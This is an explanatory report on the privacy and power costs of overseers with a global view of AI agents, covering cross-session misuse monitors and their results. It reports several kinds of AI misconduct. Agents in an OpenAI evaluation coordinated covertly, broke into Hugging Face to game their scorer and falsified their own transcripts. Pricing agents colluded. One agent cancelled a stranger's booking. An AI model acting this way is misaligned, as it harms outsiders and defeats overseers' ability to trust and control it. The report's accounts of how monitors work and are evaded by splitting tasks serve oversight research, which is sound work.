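# The power concentration cost of giving one overseer a global view of all AI agents

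## What it means for one overseer to see all agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as running code or making purchases, with little human direction. An overseer is any person, company, agency or automated system that watches agents and can act on what it sees. An overseer has a global view if it can see the activity of all agents in a system and link records across them. The argument for a global view is that some of the harm agents do shows up only when someone puts together the activity of many of them. But agents work for people, so an overseer that can watch every agent can also learn a great deal about those people. A government, a company or a thief may want that position for reasons unrelated to safety.

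### Agents and the companies that run them

A chatbot can name the best train from Paris to London, and an agent will also book the ticket, as Krook puts it in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for Australia's industry department, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. The user sets the goal but may not see any of these steps. In an Australian case recounted in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), a man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a fitness class. The agent found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

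The deployer is the company that runs agents and serves them to users. It may not have built the underlying model; Microsoft, for instance, has put OpenAI's models into its own products. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that a deployer can in principle see all of its agents' inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to keep them. Deployers are therefore an obvious place to put oversight.

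AI agents also depend on very few suppliers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. The agent market already has several potential chokepoints, which are places that so much activity passes through that whoever controls one can watch or stop the rest.

### Harm that no single record shows

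A single record, the cancellation in the booking system's log, would be enough to expose the fitness-class agent. Distributed harm is harder to find because many agents, accounts or sessions produce it together, and each looks harmless alone.

Pricing is a well-studied example. Suppose several shops on an online marketplace each let an agent set prices. Each agent is told only to earn as much as it can, and it can see its rivals' prices. The agents match each other's price cuts and often match price rises too. After many rounds, all the shops charge more than they would under real competition, although nobody ordered this and the agents exchanged no messages.

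Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, simulated such a market over 300 rounds, with two or three sellers and nine language models. With two sellers and a unit cost of 1, the competitive price (at which no seller gains by changing its price alone) was about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, was about 1.92. They scored collusion as the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers captured. All three proprietary models stayed above the competitive level even when a third seller made coordination harder.

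Lee and Park then asked whether a monitor could catch this by reading each agent's written reasoning. They compared the influences on price mentioned in the reasoning with those that statistical tests found in the agents' behaviour. In the three-seller market, GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour better than any other model's, but its prices were still above the competitive level. An accurate account of how an agent sets prices is therefore no evidence that it is competing. Reading the reasoning can still help, because the most collusive model wrote openly about cooperating, but Lee and Park conclude that it cannot be the only safeguard.

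It is unclear how far this carries over to real shops. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of identical agents sustain high prices when both give weight to future profit, and that mixing different agents weakens the effect. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices without ending the problem, while a randomly appearing competitor, a remedy that requires no monitoring, pushed prices below the competitive benchmark. Some evidence comes from actual markets, though it concerns older pricing software. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol retailing in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after algorithmic pricing arrived.

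An overseer needs fairly little data to spot the pattern, just the sellers' prices over time, side by side. Chan and colleagues suggest correlated price movements as a warning sign. But prices would also move together if the sellers were all reacting to the same rise in wholesale costs, so somebody would still have to investigate.

The other example is a crime split into legal errands. Krook imagines a user who gets past an agent's safety rules and has it organise a terrorist attack. The agent hires one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack, and others to rent storage space, find the location of a major sporting event and buy tickets to it. English law treats a person who unknowingly carries out part of a crime as an "innocent agent" and holds whoever arranged it responsible. The plot is hypothetical, but agents can already hire people for errands. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human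 Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents search for people by skill, location and price, post tasks and pay for them. Jobs so far include checking that a shop address is real and watering a tree. A person hired to buy a backpack would have little more reason to be suspicious than the people who did these jobs.

If a single agent handed out all five errands, its deployer could see the whole plan without a global view. If the organiser spread the plan over several accounts or deployers, only someone able to link the accounts would find it. One operator can run many accounts at once. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a single adversary maintaining hundreds of online personas, and a romance-scam agent holding hundreds of conversations simultaneously. How much a monitor gains by linking accounts is an empirical question.

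### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues use "visibility" for information about who uses AI agents, where, how and why, and they assess three ways of getting it.

An agent identifier is a marker attached to an agent's actions. The weakest form shows only that an agent is involved, while stronger forms also identify the agent and whose it is. The marker might be a watermark on an image or a line of text in a request to a website, and it can also include details such as the agent's permissions, safety-test results or user. Somebody has to decide which actions carry the marker and who may read it. Current practice falls well short of this proposal. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents in their index do not, by default, disclose that they are AI.

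Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens and flags or blocks what breaks a rule. Because the decision must be immediate, it suits clear rules best, such as a spending cap or a ban on a certain tool. It can also combine information from several agents, such as when many of them move money at once. It does not require storing any data, which is crucial for privacy. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes an abusive message without saving the conversation, and note that some cloud providers already offer language models to certain customers on similar terms.

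Activity logs record some or all of an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can later work out what happened. They are well suited to investigating slow harms, such as hiring bias that becomes apparent only across many companies. Investigating these harms may require keeping logs long after the agents have stopped running, and combining logs where one agent carried on another's work. More complete logs are more useful both to investigators and to anyone else who obtains them.

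Four kinds of body could hold these instruments, and each starts from a different position.

| Holder | Identifiers | Real-time monitoring | Activity logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Attaches them to its agents' actions | Can check everything its own agents take in and put out | Can record all of it |
| Tool provider, such as a bank or booking site | Reads them and can turn away agents that lack one | Can check requests to its own service | Can record those requests |
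| Cloud provider, which rents out computing power | Can ask large customers to prove that they use them | Can notice very large deployments | Can record computing use, and may infer sensitive facts from it |
| State | Can make them compulsory | Can receive alerts from the others | Can demand records from the others |

A bank may deal with agents from every deployer, but only while they are banking. A deployer can follow its own agents everywhere but has no access to anyone else's. Cloud providers matter because some users bypass deployers by downloading a model and running it themselves. The state sees little directly but can collect information from all the others, and it already does so in one part of finance. Chan and colleagues give the example of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can combine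 their data across accounts and brokers. This gives the commission a global view, but only of large traders.

### Where a global view exists by default

Whether anyone initially has a global view depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, as when a company uses agents to run its own IT help desk. Under federated governance, several organisations send agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace where rival sellers' pricing agents compete. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar parties on the public internet, and no central authority governs them.

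Only singular governance gives one party what Reid and colleagues call "unilateral reach" over the whole system. In a federated system, each participant keeps its own logs and identity records, so a company can see everything its own agents do and still miss a pattern they are part of. The marketplace operator or the participants together can build a shared monitor, but they have to agree on it or impose it. Reid and colleagues note that open environments have, by default, neither a point from which all agents can be seen nor an operator to maintain the monitoring. Outside a single organisation, someone therefore has to create the global view and, in doing so, choose who holds it.

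Even inside one organisation, the overseer's view is less complete than it sounds. The information needed to reconstruct an event may be scattered across many agents' working contexts, and agents can act faster than human reviewers can follow. Customers may also send their own agents to the help desk, and the company does not govern those agents.

However, market concentration can give one company part of a global view without anyone deciding to appoint an overseer. The three settings sort systems by who makes the rules, not by whose computers the agents run on. Ten rival sellers could all use agents that call the same company's model. None of the sellers could see into the others, but the company serving the model might be able to see all ten, subject to its privacy promises and how each customer has set things up. Given the dependence on three model families that Staufer and colleagues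 found, this arrangement would not be unusual.

### Seeing, linking, identifying and stopping

"Oversight" covers several powers, and an overseer need not have all of them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) separates monitoring an agent from overriding it. For a global view, it helps to distinguish four powers: seeing activity, linking records, identifying people and stopping agents.

Seeing agents' activity, linking their records, identifying the people behind them and stopping them are separate powers. Seeing can be momentary, as with a filter that keeps no log. Linking means establishing that two records share an operator, a plan or a market, and it can be done with code numbers instead of names. Identifying means connecting a record to a person, which can be possible for far fewer people than there are agents. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security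 researchers could establish only around 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Stopping an agent's action doesn't require a full view of the agent, since a bank can freeze a payment while knowing nothing of the agent's other business. An auditor, meanwhile, can read every log without being able to stop anything. Reid and colleagues list identity systems, logging and the authority to halt an agent as distinct controls.

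The power to stop agents is also less dependable than it looks. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that kill-switches and rollbacks may not work on agents that take irreversible actions. An agent can start other agents, which may keep running after someone shuts down the original.

In the pricing example, the overseer needs to see prices and link them across sellers, but doesn't need shoppers' names. In the errands example, it mainly needs to link records, and could wait to identify anyone until a pattern justified it. But linking can't always be kept separate from identification. One person who opens a hundred accounts can pass for a hundred people, and code numbers won't reveal this if each account gets a new one. One remedy Reid and colleagues suggest is tying every agent to a verified person. So the more a wrongdoer tries to hide, the harder it becomes to link records without also identifying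 everyone else.

### Surveillance, capture and subversion

The most direct risk is surveillance of users. Chan and colleagues argue that if agents stand in for people across a wide range of activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. This information may be easier to gather because the agents' activity already passes through the deployer. An agent that books medical appointments, answers letters and pays bills leaves a single record of things a person once did in separate places. *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan's shorter summary of the same work, lists the improper sale of personal data as another abuse. A related danger is function creep, the use of a monitoring system for purposes beyond the one that justified it.

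Capture means that an overseer comes to serve a government, company or faction instead of the purpose it was set up for. Chan and colleagues describe how this could happen if banks and websites accepted only agents from certified deployers. Users would come under strong pressure to choose those deployers, and would have few alternatives if government demands or industry influence distorted the deployers' practices. A rule meant to keep out unsafe agents would then give whoever influenced the deployers power over everyone's agents.

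Subversion happens when an outsider, an insider or a flaw in the overseer itself turns the oversight system against its purpose. Chan and colleagues mention that attackers could steal records from cloud providers with lax security. Reid and colleagues add that agents may attack or take over the infrastructure meant to verify them. The damage depends on which powers the overseer had. A thief gains little from copying a table of marketplace prices but a great deal from copying years of logs with names attached. Someone who takes over the power to stop agents could halt other people's business.

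All three costs are most severe where a few companies serve nearly everyone. Chan and colleagues note that a handful of cloud providers dominate their market, and warn that monitoring those providers' users would be equivalent to monitoring much of society. They do not reject visibility for that reason, but suggest voluntary standards, a focus on high-risk tools, and limits on how much of the record any one party can read. However, cloud oversight is most attractive for agents that no deployer can see, including those run by people trying to avoid detection, and a provider looking for those few agents would have to examine the workloads of customers who have done nothing wrong.

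## Monitors that combine evidence across accounts

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that was using its coding agent, Claude Code. The hackers, who the company believes were sponsored by a Chinese state group, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The hackers split the operation into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, which can defeat a monitor that looks at only one conversation at a time.

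Anthropic says the "sustained nature" of the attack triggered detection. It then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, say the company identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. The volume of requests may also have helped. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, and that rate can look unusual even in a single account. Combining records would matter more against a slower attacker.

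In two later cases, the individual conversations revealed even less. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three rival AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models on. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which an honest customer might also do. The campaign became obvious only when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic had a commercial interest in stopping this, though it also argues that copied models lack the originals' safeguards.

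The victims in the other case were ordinary people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of more than 20 dating apps that passed off Claude as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 users. The operator's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and the fraud was "not visible from inside any exchange".

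### Grouping similar requests from different users

Anthropic pieced together the spying operation after the break-ins had started. Brown and colleagues built a monitor to combine evidence while an attack is still under way. It handles each new request in four steps.

An ordinary monitor, itself a language model, first reads the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. An embedding model then turns the conversation into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. In the third step, the system compares this vector with its clusters, which are groups of similar conversations from all users. Each cluster has a centroid, roughly the average of its members' vectors. If the clusters are numbered from 1 to $M$, the number of the nearest one is

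$$k = \underset{j \in \{1, \dots, M\}}{\operatorname{arg\,max}} \; (e \cdot c_j)$$

Here $e$ is the new request's vector and $c_j$ is the centroid of cluster $j$. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A higher total means a closer match.

Suppose vectors had only two entries. A request at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.8 against a centroid at (1, 0) and 0.96 against one at (0.6, 0.8), so it would go to the second cluster. If the best score falls below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise the system adds it to the best-scoring cluster and adjusts that cluster's centroid.

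In the fourth step, a second language model examines the cluster, but only if the new request is suspicious without being suspicious enough to refuse outright, or if the highest suspicion scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold. Five conversations that each score 0.4 might each go unflagged, but their total of 2.0 could trigger a review. The second model sees the most suspicious entries, labelled by session, and allows or refuses the current request. Its instructions are to give more weight to signs that recur across sessions than to repetition within one.

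The system needs little enough compute to run on everyone. It searches only the list of centroids, which is much shorter than the list of stored conversations, and it rarely calls the second model. Brown and colleagues report negligible extra delay for about 99% of traffic.

The procedure doesn't require anyone's name either. It links conversations by their content, so it can connect two accounts without knowing who owns them. But it has to process everybody's conversations and, unlike a simple real-time filter, keep some of what they contain so that it can compare today's request with last week's.

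AI companies already give this reason for storing data. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse can be detected only across many requests, so the company keeps prompts to and replies from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default. Some business customers can get a temporary exemption. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts the same point about risk, but previews automated checks across conversations that would hide the content from OpenAI's staff.

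### Results in simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid simulated attacks among recordings of harmless coding-agent and web-chat sessions. The attacks were based on cybersecurity exercises, which the test policy treated as forbidden. The researchers included either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so the larger test might contain 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with fresh samples of harmless traffic.

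Recall here is the share of harmful campaigns that a monitor catches, and a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any request in it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refuses something.

With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the pooled monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. A monitor that saw one conversation at a time caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. To reach 85% recall, the pooled monitor needed a false-positive rate of 4.30%, while the single-conversation monitor had to refuse something in 9.01% of harmless conversations. Pooling also caught attacks about 30% earlier, measured by the number of harmful steps before the first refusal.

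Both monitors did better when there was less harmless traffic. At 10 to 1, the pooled monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of campaigns, at false-positive rates between 2.35% and 3.09%, and the single-conversation monitor caught 75.0% at 2.72%. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of pooling persists but shrinks as the harmless traffic grows very large. The figures above don't show how much it shrinks, because the two tests compare the monitors at different false-positive rates. A company with millions of users would probably face a ratio far higher than 100 to 1.

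The definition of a catch is also generous, since a campaign counts as caught even if the first refusal comes at its last step. Timing matters because nobody can recall stolen data once a thief has sent it out. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on records of single agent runs, and gave credit only if the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. Some set-ups did well on the usual measures, but all were poor at placing the first flag in that window when the user had split up a harmful task.

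The best evidence that pooling itself helps comes from a different exercise, in which six testers spent two months attacking successive versions of the clustering monitor. They could see all of its inner workings and made more than 100,000 attempts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Extra text within a single conversation helped only up to a point, so the improvement did not come simply from giving the monitor more to read. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, because people reused variants of them in different accounts. Brown and colleagues still do not consider the problem solved, and expect that an attacker who works hard enough can hide evidence and complete part of a task.

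### The cost in false alarms

Even a false-positive rate of 1.47% causes many wrongful refusals when the monitor checks a very large number of harmless conversations. In a million of them, it would wrongly refuse something in 14,700. If the same traffic hides 100 campaigns, a monitor with 65.8% recall would catch about 66 of them and interrupt innocent people about 220 times for each campaign caught.

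The number of interruptions per catch depends heavily on the assumption of 100 campaigns. It would be about 2,200 with 10 campaigns and about 22 with 1,000. Published data are not enough to determine the true rate. Anthropic based one analysis of cyber misuse on 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, but one campaign can use many accounts, and the bans don't include any misuse the company missed.

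On the same assumption, the results at 100 to 1 allow a comparison between the two kinds of monitor.

| Monitor | False-positive rate | Harmless conversations interrupted, per million | Campaigns caught, out of 100 | Interruptions per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.47% | 14,700 | 66 | about 220 |
| One conversation at a time | 1.47% | 14,700 | 55 | about 270 |
| Pooled | 4.30% | 43,000 | 85 | about 510 |
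| One conversation at a time | 9.01% | 90,100 | 85 | about 1,060 |

The lower half of the table gives a good reason to pool. If a company wants to catch 85 campaigns in 100, the pooled monitor wrongly refuses 47,100 fewer harmless conversations per million. People who object that pooling intrudes on innocent people, because the system processes and stores what they write, also have to consider the wrongful refusals it prevents.

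Both monitors may do worse in practice than they did in this test. If each of the 100 campaigns took ten conversations, there would be 1,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one, ten times as many as in the most dilute test, and recall would probably be lower. The harmless traffic in the test was also mostly recorded coding and web tasks, and real users' traffic is more varied.

If errors occurred at random, someone who had 50 conversations would have about a 52% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. But errors would probably be more common for people whose honest work resembles an attack, such as security staff testing their own employer's systems. According to the second model's instructions, the test policy can block legitimate defensive work and "may itself cause harm through false positives".

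Instead of refusing requests, a company could send flagged conversations to its staff. Staff would then read 14,700 harmless conversations in every million, so each mistaken flag would subject a user to a search.

### A running inventory for each user

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, link sessions by user ID rather than by subject matter. Their system tracks capabilities, meaning things an agent has produced that could form part of an attack. They chose to track capabilities rather than intent because a user can easily give a false reason for a request, while the agent's output is harder to disguise.

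Experts first draw up a list of attacks and the capabilities that each one requires. For each session, a language model reads only the agent's output and marks every capability on the list as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet then merges the marks from all of a user's sessions:

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n$$

Here $v_1$ to $v_n$ are the rows of marks from the user's $n$ sessions, and $V$ is the inventory. The symbol $\lor$ means "or", so an entry in the inventory is 1 if it was 1 in any session. For example, if an attack requires five capabilities and a user's two sessions give 10100 and 00110, the inventory is 10110, and the user holds three of the five. Magnet flags a user whose inventory covers a set share of the requirements for any attack. The inventory doesn't grow when a user repeats material or shrink after harmless sessions.

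In a test on 336 scenarios, Magnet had a recall of 75.0%, against 44.6% for a detector that used the same language model to judge each session separately. A third detector, which picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged them together, reached 72.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions, and the inventory added only three percentage points.

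Isak and Dressman also report an F1 score of 84.0% for Magnet and 61.0% for the session-by-session detector. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. Pramod and colleagues prefer to evaluate monitors by recall at a fixed false-positive rate rather than by F1, because F1 depends on how common harm is in the test data, and misuse is much rarer in real life than in a benchmark.

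Isak and Dressman describe Magnet's test set as balanced. If that means 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories, the published scores imply that Magnet caught 126 attacks and raised about 6 false alarms, so around 95% of its flags were correct. But 6 false alarms in 168 harmless histories is a false-positive rate of 3.6%. With a million harmless users and 100 attackers, the same rates would produce 75 catches and roughly 36,000 false alarms, and only about 0.2% of flags would be correct.

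An inventory reveals less than a full transcript because it records only a one or a zero for each component. It also gives a flagged user something definite to contest, since the overseer can list the components the user appears to have collected. But an inventory never shrinks unless the overseer deletes old entries, so a chemistry teacher or a security consultant could fill in a good part of one through years of honest work.

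Whoever writes the list of capabilities decides what the system looks for. The merging step would work just as well on a list of what people need to organise a strike, so function creep would require only a new list, without new software or access to more data. An outside auditor who could read the list would have a fair chance of noticing the change. A similar change would be harder to notice in a model that has learned what to flag as suspicious.

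### From linking accounts to identifying people

Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker keeps to one account. An attacker who spreads the work over several accounts leaves each inventory incomplete. They suggest, but have not yet tested, linking records by something harder to multiply than a user ID, such as a payment card, a login token, an IP address or a device fingerprint (the combination of technical details that distinguishes one phone or computer from another).

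Anthropic used several such links against the companies that were copying Claude. Anthropic says shared payment methods and coordinated timing connected the accounts, while IP addresses and request metadata helped to show who was behind them. In one campaign the metadata led to specific researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in another it matched the public profiles of senior staff at its competitor Moonshot. In these cases, the technical traces that join accounts were enough to point to particular people without anyone showing identity documents.

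Banning the accounts did not end the campaigns. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic closed. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. An overseer therefore has good reason to look for a marker that an attacker can't easily replace, and legal identity is the obvious candidate.

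After its February findings, Anthropic tightened verification for the types of account that fraudsters most often exploited, including education and security research accounts. It can now also require users to prove their identity after signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and it bans those who fail. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images, but Anthropic can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal. Identity documents are therefore stored separately from conversations, but Anthropic can access both.

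Checking ID only for suspicious users protects innocent users only to the extent that the monitor avoids flagging them. If a company demanded ID after every flag from the clustering monitor, it would do so in 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. Determined users can also come back under other names. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virus researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities.

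Many unrelated people can also share one account. Anthropic investigated one account after someone used it to draft a grant application on poxviruses, and it turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Magnet would have merged all their work into one inventory, and might have flagged an attack that none of them had planned. Linking accounts by IP address would create the same problem for people who share an office or university network. So an overseer that wants to avoid accusing the wrong people also has a reason to identify the individuals behind each account.

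The clustering monitor avoids some of this pressure because it can block a dangerous request without knowing who sent it, but it can't stop that person from trying again. A company can leave its users anonymous if it only wants to block dangerous requests and catches them in time. If it also wants to exclude the person behind the requests, it needs a way to recognise that person later.

Developers can also limit identification by requiring it only of people who want the most sensitive capabilities. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a programme that gives security researchers capabilities OpenAI restricts for ordinary accounts. Individual members must pass a government ID check and, since September 2026, log in with a credential tied to a physical device. Those who don't meet the login requirement go back to standard access. Anthropic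 favours a similar approach in biology, where the same toxin research can lead to a medicine or a weapon and filters can't reliably detect which the user intends. It proposes to verify researchers and their institutions, and to retain enough data to detect misuse.

Such programmes leave most users alone, but they must recognise a sensitive request when it arrives. The requests in a distributed attack look ordinary and can come from ordinary accounts. An overseer that used identity to connect those requests would have to identify ordinary users too.

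## AI companies as overseers of their own agents

A leading AI company already has close to a global view of the agents it runs. It can read most of their inputs and outputs, link the records, identify many of the users and cut off any user's access. Some business customers have agreements that limit what the company stores, but no other party has nearly as much access to activity on its service. Outsiders who want to check how the company uses these powers mostly depend on its cooperation, though courts and governments can compel it to act.

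### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws by running tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

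No human ordered the attack. Many of the agents had unsolvable exercises and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that an internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

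OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had already seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. A monitoring tool had also raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

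OpenAI had access to the records but wasn't looking at them together. It had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, and used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because the company had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour.

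The attack was only partly a case of distributed harm, since many of the individual transcripts looked bad enough on their own. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was arguably unauthorised. A monitor reading one transcript at a time could have raised the alarm, but it could not have shown how many agents were involved or how they were organised.

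OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and evaluation runs that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most severe alerts go to staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human involvement, which would give an automated monitor the power to stop agents as well as watch them.

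### What the joined-up records showed

Wijk and colleagues worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

This revealed a rough chain of command. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Other agents acted as recruiters. They approached agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but would produce information for the rest. Someone who saw only the end of such a run might have taken it for an ordinary crash.

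The combined records also showed that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Some refused, and OpenAI quotes one that described the activity in its reasoning as clearly unethical.

Linking the records helped the investigators check them. They picked 100 messages at random, looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one, and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Such checks were important because some agents had learned to falsify their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the agent appeared at some point to run one command while actually running another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An overseer that relies on logs therefore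 needs a second source to compare them with, at least if its agents can falsify them.

### How far the investigators depended on OpenAI

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective or whether its planned fixes would work. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems or question the main model involved themselves, so they had to ask staff for data. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed at most thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

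OpenAI's choice of data affected what the investigators found. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had used the message board. The investigators then substantially revised and expanded their report.

Wijk and colleagues disclose a subtler dependence on AI companies. METR relies on good relations with them, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

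Several groups have asked for investigations that depend less on AI companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it, a process METR says could take weeks or months. MacKenzie's *AI policy leaders urge Trump administration to investigate OpenAI security incident* reports that a coalition of researchers and policy groups asked the US government to open its own inquiry, supported by independent auditors.

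Privacy was a comparatively small obstacle in this case because the agents were working on test exercises, not for customers. OpenAI could show outsiders more than a thousand complete transcripts without revealing what its users were doing. An equally thorough investigation of agents working for customers would reveal what those customers were doing. The outside investigator would become another party with a global view unless someone limited what it could read, for instance by splitting custody of the logs.

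### The order to keep deleted chats

A court order can override a company's promise to delete a conversation. *The New York Times* and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduces their work. In January 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the case, refused their request to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs. But she asked whether the company could set aside the chats that users had asked it to delete, or anonymise them. OpenAI replied that users expected deletion and that many privacy laws provide for it.

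By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would save those chats voluntarily. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked it to delete them or a privacy law might require it to.

OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. The court order to keep them covered free accounts, most paid personal accounts, and businesses that used OpenAI's models through its API without a zero-retention agreement. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), published on 5 June, about three weeks after the order, OpenAI called the demand an overreach and said it was appealing. Until then, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, OpenAI had not told users that it was saving chats they believed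 they had deleted.

OpenAI's obligation to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the two sides. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The retention period had grown from 30 days to more than four months, with no fixed end for the chats OpenAI still had to keep.

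OpenAI stored the retained chats separately. Only its small legal and security team could access them, and it audited the team's use of the data. The news organisations obtained other conversations through a different set of orders. They first asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. It later proposed to hand over only the conversations that matched certain search terms, but Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. District Judge Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

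National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains how the judges weighed privacy. Wang relied on the sample's small size relative to the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the material. OpenAI cited an earlier wiretap case, but Stein considered it different because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to the company. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

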